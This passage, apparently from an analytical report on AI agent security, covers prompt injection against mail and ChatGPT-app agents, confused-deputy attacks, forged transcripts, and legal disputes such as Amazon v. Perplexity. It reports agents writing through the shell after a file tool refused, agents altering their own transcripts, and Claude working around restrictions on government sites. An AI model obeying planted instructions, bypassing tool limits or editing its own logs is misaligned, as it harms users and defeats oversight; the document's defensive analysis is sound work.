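The other case studies also suggest that a sandbox misses the main danger. Christodorescu and colleagues examine eleven attacks on agents and name the security principles each one violated. All eleven broke the rule that secret data should not flow to untrusted places and that untrusted data should not steer trusted parts of the system. In six of them, the agent also had more access than it needed. But some of the remedies they suggest are plain confinement, such as making an agent's settings file unchangeable or blocking connections to arbitrary servers, so a good sandbox would have prevented several of these attacks. It would have done little to stop the attack on Operator, which used only the user's own browser sessions.

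### Effects on other people's computers

An agent can also do harm in places that no sandbox on the user's machine covers. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude acted in unintended ways on outside organisations' systems, by exploiting a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form or working around restrictions. Some of these systems were websites belonging to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact, and considers them much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it disclosed in July and September.

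These cases belong here because their effects ended up outside the virtual machine. A virtual machine protects the computer that runs the agent, and the owner can restore the virtual machine to an earlier state within minutes. But restoring it doesn't withdraw a form the agent has submitted, because the form is on someone else's server. This kind of harm doesn't require a planted instruction, since the model can choose a bad way to carry out an honest request.

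IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that after these actions, Anthropic restricted some types of internet access for its models during testing. This is also a form of confinement, and tests can often run without the live internet. But an agent that files forms, books travel or buys things for someone needs the access that Anthropic removed.

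### A trusted base that works most of the time

In present agents, it is mostly the model that determines whose instruction the agent is following, and Christodorescu and colleagues regard this as the central difficulty. A system's trusted computing base is the set of parts that must work correctly, even under attack, for the rest to be secure. On a phone, these parts include the hardware and the kernel, which are deterministic. A processor designed to block the execution of data does so every time. The researchers ask the reader to imagine building on a processor that did so only most of the time. Anyone who relies on a model to recognise that a piece of text is not an instruction is in that position.

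Even a check that rarely fails will probably let an attack through after enough attempts. Suppose a check misses 1% of attempts and the attempts are independent. The chance that all *n* attempts fail is 0.99ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is about 63% for 100 attempts and about 95% for 300, and an attacker can send 300 emails for almost nothing.

Real attempts are not independent. A message that fails once may fail every time, which helps the defender, while an attacker who learns from each failure does better than the formula predicts. In Anthropic's test of Claude Opus 4.7, single attempts succeeded 0.1% of the time. At that rate, the formula predicts a 9.5% chance of success within 100 attempts, but Anthropic measured around 5–6%, even though the attackers could adapt. The comparison is rough, and rounding in the 0.1% may explain much of the difference. Independence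 matters less when an attacker has many targets. If the same message worked on 0.1% of a million mailboxes, the attacker would have about a thousand bank statements, whether or not the failures were independent.

Lower error rates would reduce these numbers, but Christodorescu and colleagues have two further objections. First, nobody can yet prove that a language model enforces its policy, as engineers sometimes can for a kernel or a small monitor. Second, models work internally with continuous quantities, so attackers can use optimisation methods to search for inputs that look harmless but cause a violation. The average error rate on ordinary messages is a poor guide to how a model handles such inputs.

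Pirch and colleagues would keep the model out of the trusted base, which works for many questions. For example, the runtime can check without the model's help whether a file is inside the project folder. But deciding whether the user wanted the bank statement to go to that address means interpreting a request in ordinary language and a day's worth of mail, and the model is the component that does this. A designer who leaves that question to the model has put the model back into the trusted base.

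Deterministic information from other sources can narrow the gap. Christodorescu and colleagues mention SkillFence, which uses a person's browsing history and installed apps to correct a voice assistant's mistakes about which service the person meant. A mail agent could similarly check recipients against the user's address book. This would catch the stranger in the example, but it would also delay a first message to a new plumber. The researchers consider it challenging, "perhaps impossible", to build provable defences on a probabilistic base.

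### What agents lack on the inside

In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to establish how much of an operating system's protection also exists in agents. The title refers to a processor's privilege levels, or rings. The kernel runs in ring 0 and ordinary programs run in ring 3. In an agent, whatever the model writes takes effect with the user's full authority, whether the model was following instructions from the user, a web page or a downloaded skill. Taken literally, the title exaggerates, because the kernel still restricts an agent on a laptop as it does any ordinary program. The title's point is that the agent itself has no lower privilege level for text from untrusted sources.

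Pirch and colleagues treated the model as an untrusted user. Li and colleagues instead treat the model and its context as the processor, and the runtime around them as the operating system. They took 116 mechanisms in 19 areas from standard operating systems textbooks and looked for each one in agents, using product documentation, source code and published research. Starting from the textbooks let them notice missing mechanisms, which a list of known attacks would tend to leave out.

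| Verdict | What it means | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Isomorphic | Works in agents essentially as it does in an operating system | 11 |
| Degraded | The function exists, but its protection depends on the model's obedience or on a check that another route avoids | 26 |
| Missing | The researchers found no counterpart | 65 |
| Mutated | Present, but different enough that the usual reasoning no longer holds | 14 |

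Of the 11 mechanisms that carried over intact, seven are functions, such as reading files, and only four are protections. The four protections are hooks (code that can intercept a tool call), separate address spaces, virtualisation and sandboxing, and all of them act at the boundary between the agent and the host machine. Most of the missing mechanisms are protections that would act within the agent, and putting the agent in a sandbox does not supply any of them. They are privilege levels, limits on resources, trustworthy logs, and transactions, which ensure that a program completes either all the steps of an operation or none.

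The counts look more exact than the evidence supports. The verdicts on 84 of the 116 mechanisms rest on the researchers' own analysis of documentation and design. They tested 25 in thirteen experiments on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, all running the same model with no one present to approve anything. Sixteen results agreed with the analysis, seven made it more precise, and two changed a verdict from missing to degraded. The researchers calculate that at least half of the 116 would still be missing if the untested verdicts changed at the same rate. However, they chose the 25 because they were hard to settle from documents, so the rate may not apply to the others. None of the experiments measured how often an attack succeeds.

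One experiment shows a degraded protection. Gemini CLI's file tool refused to write outside the project folder, even in the mode that bypasses approvals. But in all five runs with a real model, the agent wrote the file through the shell, and in four of them it did so after the file tool had refused. This is an argument for confining the whole process, as Codex does in its default mode with a kernel sandbox, rather than adding protections to one tool at a time.

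### A monitor that passes the test and approves the theft

Li and colleagues also judged eleven kinds of defence against the three conditions for a reference monitor. The results fall into two groups, depending on whether the defence is part of the text the model reads or outside the model.

| Defence | Covers every access | Safe from alteration | Verifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the system prompt | No | No | No |
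| Markers around untrusted text | No | No | No |
| Training the model to rank sources of instructions | Partly | No | No |
| Training the model to separate instructions from data | Partly | No | No |
| Hooks that intercept tool calls | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Information-flow control, or a separate model for untrusted text | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Limits on which tools the agent may call | Yes | Yes | Partly |
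| Monitoring that predicts violations | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Constraints in a formal rule language | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Formal policy enforcement | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A sandbox on the host machine | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The researchers conclude that neither careful wording nor training can turn a rule in the prompt into a reference monitor. The last row of the table is awkward for defenders of confinement, because the host sandbox meets all three conditions and still fails in the mail example. It would check every access, resist tampering and allow the bank statement to be sent. "Verifiable" here means that someone can examine the policy in advance, which is easier than verifying the enormous Linux kernel that enforces it. Anderson's conditions establish whether a monitor enforces its policy reliably, not whether the policy is good, and a policy about files and addresses does not cover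 a stranger's instructions.

A defence outside the agent's model also falls short if it depends on another model. Claude Code and Codex can both use a second model to decide whether an action may proceed. When the researchers simulated failures of that model, such as empty or malformed replies, both agents failed safely by blocking the action in all ten combinations. But the second model reads the text of the action it is judging, and in Codex it also reads tool output and the agent's justification. An attacker who can influence the agent can therefore influence some of what the second model reads. The researchers did not try to deceive the second model in either agent, so the experiment did not measure how easily an attacker could do so.

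### Problems that operating systems did not have

Most of the gaps have a conventional remedy that could be built. Li and colleagues identify five problems for which the conventional remedy would not work without changes, because it relies on something agents lack.

The agent writes its own log, so an investigator has no independent record to check it against. Claude Code and Codex CLI both altered their own transcripts in tests run in the mode that bypasses approvals. When resuming a saved session, all three agents also accepted a forged transcript entry as a message from the user, in all eight runs for each agent. Anyone who can edit that file can therefore give the agent instructions as if they were the user, though an attacker with that access to the machine may already have easier options.

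Agents also have no trusted clock. When the researchers put a false date in a note, it had no effect in 30 runs because the agents checked the computer's own clock. But a false time from a tool fooled them in all 15 runs. This matters if an agent has to decide whether a certificate has expired or a ban on software changes has ended. Error messages are another weak point. A kernel reports a failed operation with a code, but a tool describes the failure to the agent in ordinary language, so whoever controls the wording can influence what the agent does next.

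The fifth problem is that tokens, the units of text by which companies charge for language models, are a computing resource that costs money. An attacker can run up a bill by keeping an agent busy, and Li and colleagues argue that no operating-system limit covers this. The problem is older than they suggest, at least on phones, where text messages have long cost money and researchers proposed spending limits as a form of app permission as early as 2011. A token budget looks like one of the easier protections to carry over. The missing record of who said what is a more serious problem for the mail agent, because every rule about whose instructions count depends on that record.

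### People and apps were deceived before

Li and colleagues class prompt injection as a confused-deputy attack of the kind Hardy described, not as one of the new problems, and say it needs no new theory. This supports the most obvious reply to the argument, that agents have merely inherited a weakness phones always had. People also forward bank statements to fraudsters, but hardly anyone concludes from this that file permissions are useless.

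This argument has some merit, and Anthropic drew a similar comparison after its phishing exercise. A current model may well resist a crude fraud better than a tired person does. But the agent is more exposed, because it reads every message in full, while a person skims most of the day's mail and ignores the rest. In the Copilot case, the attack did not require deceiving the victim. Wording that deceives one copy of a model also has a good chance of deceiving the others, so an attacker can test a message on a private copy before sending it to anyone.

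Phone apps were confused deputies too. *Permission Re-Delegation* (Felt, Wang and colleagues, 2011) describes how an Android app that lacked a permission could get an app that had it to act on its behalf. For example, the Settings app turned Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and location tracking on or off when it received a certain message. Its developers expected the message to come from the app's own buttons, but Settings accepted it from any app on the phone. The kernel kept the two apps apart throughout, and the system granted the request because Settings had the necessary permission.

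Felt and colleagues examined 872 apps and found that 320 of them (37%) held sensitive permissions and accepted messages from other apps without requiring a permission. These apps were candidates for the attack but had not been shown to be vulnerable. Of the 16 apps that came with Android 2.2, 11 were candidates, and the researchers built working attacks on five, using 15 separate vulnerabilities. The sandbox did not solve the confused-deputy problem on phones, so agents have not broken a protection that used to hold.

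The remedy they proposed shows more clearly where the comparison ends. They called it IPC Inspection, after inter-process communication, the messages that apps send one another. When a requester R sends a message to a deputy D, the system reduces the deputy's permissions to those that both hold:

P′(D) = P(D) ∩ P(R)

P(D) and P(R) are the two apps' permissions before the message, and P′(D) is the deputy's remaining permissions. A game without the Wi-Fi permission can still send its message to Settings, but Settings can no longer change the Wi-Fi while handling it. The system starts a new copy of the deputy for such messages when it can, so the copy the user is working with keeps its permissions. The researchers' prototype stopped every attack they had found.

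Under this rule, the mail agent would lose all its rights on the user's accounts after reading the stranger's message, because the stranger has none. This would stop it from forwarding the bank statement, but also from entering the meeting. Using a separate copy of the agent for each message would help until one copy had to report to another, because the report could carry the stranger's instruction.

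IPC Inspection would not even apply here, because it does not reduce an app's permissions when the app receives an answer to its own request. The agent asked the mail service for the messages, and the stranger's text arrived as part of the answer. Felt and colleagues acknowledged that a malicious answer could mislead a privileged app, but they thought this was uncommon and accepted the risk to keep apps working. For example, an app called Beer Cloud used a barcode scanner to identify a beer and then sent the user's location to a server to find bars that sold it. The scanner had no permission to use location, so if Beer Cloud had lost that permission on receiving the barcode, it could not have found the bars. The researchers also excluded cases in which an app leaks data that it obtained legitimately, as the mail agent does with the statement.

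Developers could repair many of the 2011 flaws one at a time, because each app had a limited number of entry points and a program could search the code behind them. Google fixed several after the researchers reported them. But an agent takes in text from every mail, page and file it opens, and most of its work is reading the answers to its own requests. The case that Android's researchers could leave open because it was rare is therefore the normal case for an agent. The stricter rule they rejected would have kept the bank statement in the mailbox, but it would also have stopped the agent from adding Thursday's meeting to the calendar.

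## Whether an app may refuse an agent the user has allowed

A bank that worries about misled agents can refuse to let any agent use its app, instead of working out where each instruction came from. Android gives developers a similar power over other apps by requiring the user, the developer and the platform all to consent. An agent that reads the screen and taps the buttons can act without the developer's consent, because it uses the app the way the phone's owner does. The leaders of Signal, an encrypted messaging app, want developers to be able to keep such agents out. ByteDance and Perplexity, which make agents, argue that the user's permission is enough.

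### Signal's case for keeping agents out

Signal encrypts each message on the sender's phone, and only the recipient's phone can decrypt it. Once that phone displays the text, the message stays private only if the operating system keeps other software away from it. In *AI Agent, AI Spy*, a talk at the hacker conference 39C3 in December 2025, Signal Foundation president Meredith Whittaker and her colleague Udbhav Tiwari argued that developers of secure apps have always relied on the operating system to be neutral, managing memory and files without monitoring what apps display. They argued that a built-in agent ends this neutrality because it has to observe what the user does across all apps in order to act on it.

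Their main example is Recall, a Windows feature that keeps a record of what has appeared on the user's screen. An attacker who obtains the record can read Signal messages without breaking encryption, and can also see any financial and health data the user has looked at. They also name Google's Magic Cue and OpenAI's browser Atlas. They think the companies that develop these systems ultimately control them, rather than users or app developers.

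Whittaker extended the argument to prompt injection in a January 2026 interview at Davos, reported in The Star's *AI agents ‘perilous’ for secure apps such as Signal, Whittaker says*. An agent with broad access to a phone gathers data from many apps into its context, so someone who hijacks the agent can get all of it. Whittaker concludes that Signal's encryption then "no longer matters". This is a little too strong, since encryption would still keep anyone who intercepts messages on the network from reading them. But it would not protect a conversation from someone who controls an agent on either phone.

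Tiwari and Whittaker make four demands, which they describe as a "tourniquet". The most important is an official way for developers to mark an app as sensitive, so that agents in the operating system or other apps have no access to it by default. Users should also be able to allow or deny AI access for each app separately. Companies should explain in plain language what data their agents use and how they protect it, and the law should protect researchers who look for flaws. Signal currently has to keep its messages out of Windows screenshots with a feature meant for copy protection, a workaround that Tiwari and Whittaker do not consider a lasting solution.

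The outline of their talk leaves open what should happen when a developer marks an app as sensitive and the user wants the agent to read it anyway. If the marking is only a default, the user can overrule it, and the demand is fairly modest. If the developer's decision is final, Signal could block an agent that the user has good reason to use. For instance, someone who cannot see the screen may prefer an agent to an ordinary screen reader.

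A good reason not to leave the matter entirely to the user is that a person who lets an agent read a group chat also decides for everyone else in the group. Sacks (2026), in *China's Agentic AI Controversy*, asks about bystanders whose data is in shared chats and files. No app can stop a user from showing a chat to a friend, but an agent may send the contents of every chat to a company's servers, and the other participants have no way of finding out.

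### The case that the user's permission is enough

Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional agent called the Assistant. Amazon sued Perplexity in 2025 to keep the Assistant out of its online store. According to Judge Smith (2026) in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Perplexity argues that the Assistant is ordinary software with no intentions of its own, so whatever it does on the user's instructions is the user's act. Perplexity compares it to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and payment details at Amazon's checkout. Amazon replies that Safari passively displays pages, while the Assistant acts autonomously on directions from Perplexity's servers.

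ByteDance, the Chinese company behind the Doubao assistant, has said that it operates other companies' apps only with the user's explicit consent. Sacks argues that the user's consent is enough, because the data belongs to the owner of the device, who has already asked the agent to act on it.

The argument has some force, because people are generally free to use tools for things they may do by hand. A service that can block tools may also do so for bad reasons, such as keeping out a shopping agent because it compares prices with other shops. Some of Perplexity's supporters don't sell agents. According to Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*, the institute and the American Civil Liberties Union urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the anti-hacking laws.

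However, Android has never treated the user's permission as sufficient for everything, as its rule on apps' private files shows. Consent to an agent is also rather vague. A user who lets an agent operate a banking app has agreed to the tasks they have in mind, but not to whatever a stranger's email may lead the agent to do there.

Nearly everyone in the dispute has money at stake. Amazon sells advertising in its store. It also offers a shopping assistant, Rufus, and a tool called Buy For Me that makes purchases across brands (Insurance Journal, 2025). According to *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026), Perplexity told the appeals court that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with ads. Perplexity has spent large sums on Comet and needs access to shops if the Assistant is to buy anything. ByteDance stands to gain traffic and data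 that now stay inside the apps of its competitors Tencent and Alibaba. Signal is the exception because it belongs to a nonprofit foundation and collects little data about its users, although its reputation depends on keeping their messages private.

A company's commercial motive is a reason to assess its objections one by one, since a security objection can still be valid. In a letter to Perplexity of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) made a commercial objection that Comet did not offer customers the option of adding products to an existing delivery. Amazon also complained that Comet deliberately avoided being identified as an agent, which made security risks harder to manage. The validity of this second objection does not depend on Amazon's advertising business.

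### How software taps the screen for the user

Software that operates other apps is much older than AI agents. People who cannot see or touch a screen need a program that reads the contents aloud and presses the buttons for them, and Android provides accessibility services for this purpose. Once the user switches one on in the settings, it can read the text and layout of whatever app is open, and click, swipe and type there. An accessibility service has to reach across the boundaries between apps to be useful.

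A second route is the INJECT_EVENTS permission, which lets a program send simulated touches and key presses to any app. Android reserves it for software signed with the same key as the system. A downloaded app therefore cannot ask the user for it, and the phone's manufacturer decides which software gets it. The permission covers only input, so an agent using it also needs a way to see the screen.

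The sandbox cannot separate an agent's input from the user's own because it checks which app is making a request, and the agent gets the other app to make the request. If an agent taps "Transfer" in a banking app, the banking app contacts the bank's server from its own process, with its own user ID and the customer's login. The agent has not opened any of the banking app's files. The part of Android that handles input has a record that a program supplied the touch, since it checked that program's permission, but the kernel does not use this information when the banking app goes online. Protected Confirmation would stop the agent because it requires a physical button press, but ordinary taps don't have this protection.

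Criminals have exploited accessibility services for years. A typical banking trojan poses as a harmless app, such as a video player, and persuades the user to grant it accessibility access. It can then read one-time codes from the screen and tap "Allow" on permission prompts. SharkBot, which appeared in 2021, used this access to fill in and send transfers inside the victim's genuine banking app. Fraud checks that look for an unfamiliar device are of little use against this, because the transfer comes from the customer's usual phone.

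Google has responded by restricting who may use these services. Google Play requires apps to disclose and obtain consent for any use of them other than helping people with disabilities. Android 13 made the services harder to switch on for apps from outside an app store. Android 14 lets developers mark parts of an app's screen as sensitive, so that only services declared as tools for people with disabilities can read or operate them.

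This last measure is close to what Signal is asking for, and it keeps screen readers working. But it relies on honest declarations, which Google can check more easily for apps in its own store. It also applies only to accessibility services, so it does not restrict an assistant that captures the screen and taps using its own permissions.

Phone makers have used accessibility services for their assistants too. Sacks describes a study by the Nanfang Compliance Technology Research Institute, a Chinese think tank, which evaluated six smartphones with AI agents. The agents could see bank card passwords and chat logs, and click and swipe without notifying the user. Some phones switched the access off after a task, while others switched it on to hail a ride with the Didi app and left it on. Privacy experts told the institute that users should get a notice before an agent uses these features and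 a switch to control them, but the researchers found practice "rather chaotic".

### The Doubao phone

In early December 2025, ByteDance and ZTE released the Nubia M153, a limited-edition phone with the Doubao agent built into its operating system. Sacks calls it the first smartphone of this kind. ByteDance could not have obtained the INJECT_EVENTS permission for a downloaded app, but ZTE, as the phone's manufacturer, could grant it. Of the three parties whose consent Android normally requires, the platform and the user had agreed, but the developers of the other apps had not.

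When the user assigns a task that needs planning, the phone uploads an image of the screen at each step. ByteDance's model selects the next action, and the agent on the phone performs it by tapping or typing. This works with any app a person could operate, even if its developer offers no programming interface.

Many of China's biggest apps blocked the phone within days, including Alibaba's shopping site Taobao and the payment service Alipay. Tencent said the phone had triggered high-risk security controls in WeChat, its messaging app, which many people in China also use for payments and bookings. Banks objected that they could not distinguish the agent's actions from the customer's, which makes fraud harder to detect.

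Apps could block the agent even if its taps looked the same as the owner's, presumably because they recognised the phone, its software or an unusual pattern of use. Blocking the phone is a crude way to refuse an agent, because it may also affect an owner who is using the app by hand. Sacks wonders whether anyone would buy a phone if it meant giving up services that are essential to daily life in China.

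ByteDance made concessions in the first week of December. It stopped the agent from operating WeChat and restricted its use in financial apps, in some games, and for collecting rewards that apps offer active users. These are mostly the areas where a mistaken or dishonest tap does the most damage, though ByteDance also withdrew the agent from WeChat because Tencent had refused it.

Privacy was a separate concern. In a video that spread on Chinese social media, a user found that their bank balance was visible on other devices logged in to their Doubao account. An industry expert said in the *Southern Metropolis Daily* that the company's servers process the images of the screen but neither store them nor use them for training. The agent's long-term memory is off by default, and what it remembers, such as how the user likes their coffee, stays on the phone. This does not explain why a balance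 appeared on a second device, unless the phone shares the agent's answers separately from the images. In March 2026, Sacks still considered it unclear what data leaves the phone.

By then, ByteDance was exploring partnerships with Lenovo, Vivo and other manufacturers, and Sacks thought ByteDance might later sell AI phones abroad. Chinese industry contacts had told Sacks that regulators were watching how people used the phone before deciding whether to intervene. Samsung had taken a more cautious approach with its Galaxy S26. The phone's agent works mainly through interfaces that the 200 leading apps have given it access to, but Samsung is also developing a fallback that reads the screen and clicks like a person.

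Alipay, which had blocked the Doubao phone, has a portal called Zhixiabao through which AI agents can order food and use financial services. ByteDance's defenders could reasonably take this as evidence that Alipay objected to a competitor's agent and not to agents in general. But there is also a security reason to prefer such a portal, because Alipay can tell when an agent is making a request through it and can limit what the agent may do.

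### Consent from the user and the app

One proposal in the Chinese debate is dual authorisation, under which an agent needs consent from both the user and the app it operates. Sacks describes a version in which apps would authorise agents according to criteria negotiated between companies. Under dual authorisation, the Doubao agent would have needed Taobao's consent as well as the phone owner's. Developers would regain the control they lost when agents could use INJECT_EVENTS to operate their apps.

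Apps can already give this second consent by offering functions to agents, for example through an MCP server or Android's AppFunctions. A developer who publishes a function for booking a table has agreed only to let agents book tables. In China, the mapping app Gaode and the office app Feishu support MCP, but Meituan, which sells tickets and takes restaurant reservations, does not. With dual authorisation, an agent planning an evening out could look up the route but not book anything through Meituan.

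This example also shows a drawback of the proposal, which is that any one developer can stop a task that involves five apps. The problem is worse in China because WeChat and Alipay each combine many services in a closed system that shares little data with outsiders. A right to refuse would give their owners considerable power over everyone else's agents. If companies negotiate the criteria among themselves, the owners of the largest apps will probably have the most influence.

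Some Chinese experts therefore want to use competition law to regulate the agents as gatekeepers. Doubao, for instance, could not direct shoppers to the store on Douyin, which ByteDance also owns. This would restrain ByteDance if its agent became the main way into other apps. But it would not stop Tencent from refusing a competitor's agent for commercial reasons, which would need a separate rule.

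As of March 2026, dual authorisation was a proposal, and no rule in China prevented manufacturers from granting INJECT_EVENTS to an AI agent. The country's data protection law, modelled on the European Union's, does apply to personal information that agents handle. It relies on consent, a defined purpose for collecting data, and collecting no more than that purpose requires. The legal scholar Wang Yuan points out that companies cannot determine the ultimate purpose in advance when an agent chooses its own steps. Wang suggests consent that changes with the task, but warns that large numbers of pop-up boxes would be ineffective.

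Other proposals would restrict agents without giving apps a veto. Chen Tianhao of Tsinghua University recommends standards, possibly mandatory, that would make an agent stop and return control to the user when it detects a high-risk action such as a payment. Another proposal would require phones to process chat logs and photo albums locally. An alliance of financial technology companies has published preliminary guidelines for agents in finance. Sacks reports no binding government rules for agents, though industry experts expected them once the technology was better understood.

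### Amazon v. Perplexity

American courts have considered much the same question on the web, where no phone sandbox separates the agent from the service. Before Perplexity released its Comet browser, Amazon told the company's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed in its store. Perplexity released Comet anyway, and Amazon objected again when Comet's Assistant began shopping there. The dispute centered on how the Assistant identified itself. Browsers send websites a short piece of text called a user-agent string, which names the software making the request. Perplexity chose not to use one that would reveal when the agent was active, so Amazon could not easily block the agent without also blocking the customer. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly altered the string after Amazon blocked the Assistant.

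Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal law against hacking, and California's equivalent. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while the case continues. Chesney had called the case close, but she found strong evidence that Comet entered customers' accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". On this reading, the user's permission is not enough when the service objects.

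Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that Chesney relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Power Ventures ran a site that combined a person's contacts from several social networks, and it sent promotional messages through Facebook with its users' agreement. The court held it liable because it continued after Facebook told it in writing to stop. Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems and to destroy the data they had obtained from them. The order never took effect, because Chesney delayed it for a week to let Perplexity appeal, and on 17 March Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported that the Ninth Circuit had put it on hold.

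On 4 August, three judges of the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. Smith's opinion for the panel depends on the meaning of "access". The CFAA punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, so a court must establish who accessed the computer before it considers whether they had permission. Comet runs on the user's own computer and fetches pages from Amazon like any browser. The Assistant takes screenshots of those pages and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions for the next step. Perplexity's servers never connect to Amazon's. Smith reasoned that the Assistant is a tool, not a person, so the user is the one who accesses the store.

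The panel gave two further reasons for reading the CFAA narrowly. The CFAA is mainly a criminal law, and courts interpret ambiguous criminal laws in the defendant's favour. Amazon's reading could also have made ordinary customers criminally liable for helping Perplexity get into the store. Smith noted that the court in *Power Ventures* had assumed that the company accessed Facebook's computers and had focused on whether that access was authorised.

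The ruling favored Perplexity, but it did not establish that a user's permission overrides a service's objection. Because the judges found that the user was the one accessing the store, they did not need to decide whether Amazon was entitled to keep the agent out. They also left open whether Perplexity might be liable under other laws, or if the facts about its control over the Assistant were different. In a footnote, Smith wrote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service with customers.

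The panel was unimpressed by Amazon's evidence of harm. Amazon claimed in its declarations that the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method, which the judges considered too abstract. On security, Perplexity argued that Amazon's own expert had been unable to reproduce all the risks and that Perplexity had since addressed them. Only one of the cyber risks in the expert's declaration involved a shopping site, which was not Amazon. The panel's judgement of the evidence in this one case does not mean that shopping agents are safe from prompt injection.

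WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) concludes from the opinion that companies should avoid direct connections between their own servers and the sites their agents use. This advice may conflict with security. One way to confine a web agent is to run its browser on the maker's servers, away from the user's files and other logged-in accounts, but then the maker's servers connect directly to the site. The design the judges accepted runs in the user's own browser, where a misled agent may find many open sessions.

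Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court refused on 10 September, so the August ruling stands. The case continues in the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals judges. According to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026), Amazon claims that Perplexity's own servers contradicted something Perplexity had told the court. Smith had limited the decision to the facts on record, so a successful challenge to those facts could reopen the question of access.

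Amazon had begun blocking another agent, Meta's new assistant Muse, the evening before. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, reports that Amazon had first asked Meta to remove its store from Muse, and Meta declined. Amazon objects that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at the launch that Muse keeps these details in secure storage and can use them without seeing them. Amazon's spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which Amazon thinks should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

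According to Constantin, both moves rely on contract law instead of hacking law. People who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that an unauthorised agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed". This answers Perplexity's argument more directly than the hacking claim did. If the agent's acts are the user's acts, they are bound by the promises the user made when opening the account, and a user who promised not to use an agent cannot override that promise by giving one permission.

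It is still unclear whether a court will enforce such a term against an agent's maker, since the customer, not the maker, agreed to it. Amazon could instead close the accounts of customers who use agents, but it would lose their business.

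## Whether tools stay isolated when one model reads all their output

Many companies build tools for agents, and a user may have a dozen connected at once from unrelated developers. Even if each tool runs in its own sandbox, it can still influence how the agent uses the others, because all their results enter the same context.

### Apps inside ChatGPT

OpenAI introduced apps that run inside ChatGPT in October 2025 and opened a store for them in December. The catalogue grew from 122 apps that month to 888 by early May 2026 (Wang, Jha and Lin, 2026, *Confused ChatGPT*). Once a user connects an app, the model can call its tools in any conversation, even if the user doesn't mention the app.

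An app's developer runs an MCP server that provides the app's tools. The app can also show an interface in the chat, such as a map or a booking form, which ChatGPT loads in a sandboxed frame with its own web address. The browser keeps this frame separate from the main ChatGPT page. When the researchers tried to make one app call another app's tools directly, they got an error every time. This design is reasonable by the standards of a phone sandbox.

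But the apps share the conversation, which contains the user's messages, the model's answers, and every app's calls and results, with no dependable record of which app wrote what. OpenAI also gives apps a documented way to post a follow-up message into the conversation. Wang and colleagues found 75 apps that used it, and the examples they checked by hand were harmless. For instance, a language-learning app prompts the model for a practice sentence after each quiz.

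A malicious app can use the same function to turn the model into a confused deputy. Suppose a user planning a trip to Tokyo has connected a sightseeing app and a hotel app. The sightseeing app returns a genuine list of viewpoints, but it also posts an instruction about hotels. When the user later asks for a hotel, the model follows that instruction and uses the hotel app to search in Osaka instead of Tokyo. The hotel app has handled the request correctly, but the user will probably blame it or assume that ChatGPT made a mistake.

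In the researchers' other attack, the planted text contains an instruction to call the hotel app immediately, even though the user hasn't asked for a hotel. This could do more harm if the tool makes bookings or sends messages, but users are more likely to notice an action they didn't request. The researchers consider the delayed attack more reliable because the model is already about to call the hotel app when the instruction takes effect.

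The researchers built both apps themselves, kept them out of the store, and tested six models that ChatGPT offered in May 2026. Both attacks worked on all six, although one model required different wording. The researchers ran several fresh conversations for each combination but report only that the attacks succeeded, not how often. An attack that works once in twenty attempts would look the same in their results as one that works every time. The experiment shows that separate sandboxes do not prevent this influence, but it doesn't measure how likely users are to suffer from it.

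When the researchers put instructions in the structured data that a tool returned, GPT 5.5 Thinking read them but did not follow any version they tried. Instructions in a tool's description did work. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) describes a form of this attack in which one tool's description changes how the agent uses other tools, even if the agent never calls the first one.

Wang and colleagues reported their findings to OpenAI on 9 March 2026. OpenAI acknowledged the report but ruled it out of scope for its bug bounty programme, which treats prompt injection as model behaviour and not as a flaw in the platform. The function was still available to every connected app in May. OpenAI's classification fits this case badly, because the attack depends on the platform putting unrelated companies' text into one conversation. OpenAI reviews apps before it publishes them, which may stop some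 attackers, but an app can fetch the text of its messages from the developer's server after the review.

### Old attacks on websites return

For decades, web browsers have had to keep apart parties that don't trust each other. Their main protection is the same-origin policy, which generally stops one site's scripts from reading another site's pages. Attackers found two well-known ways around it. In cross-site scripting, a site displays text from an attacker and the browser runs it as part of the page. In cross-site request forgery, a malicious page makes the browser send a request to another site where the user is logged in.

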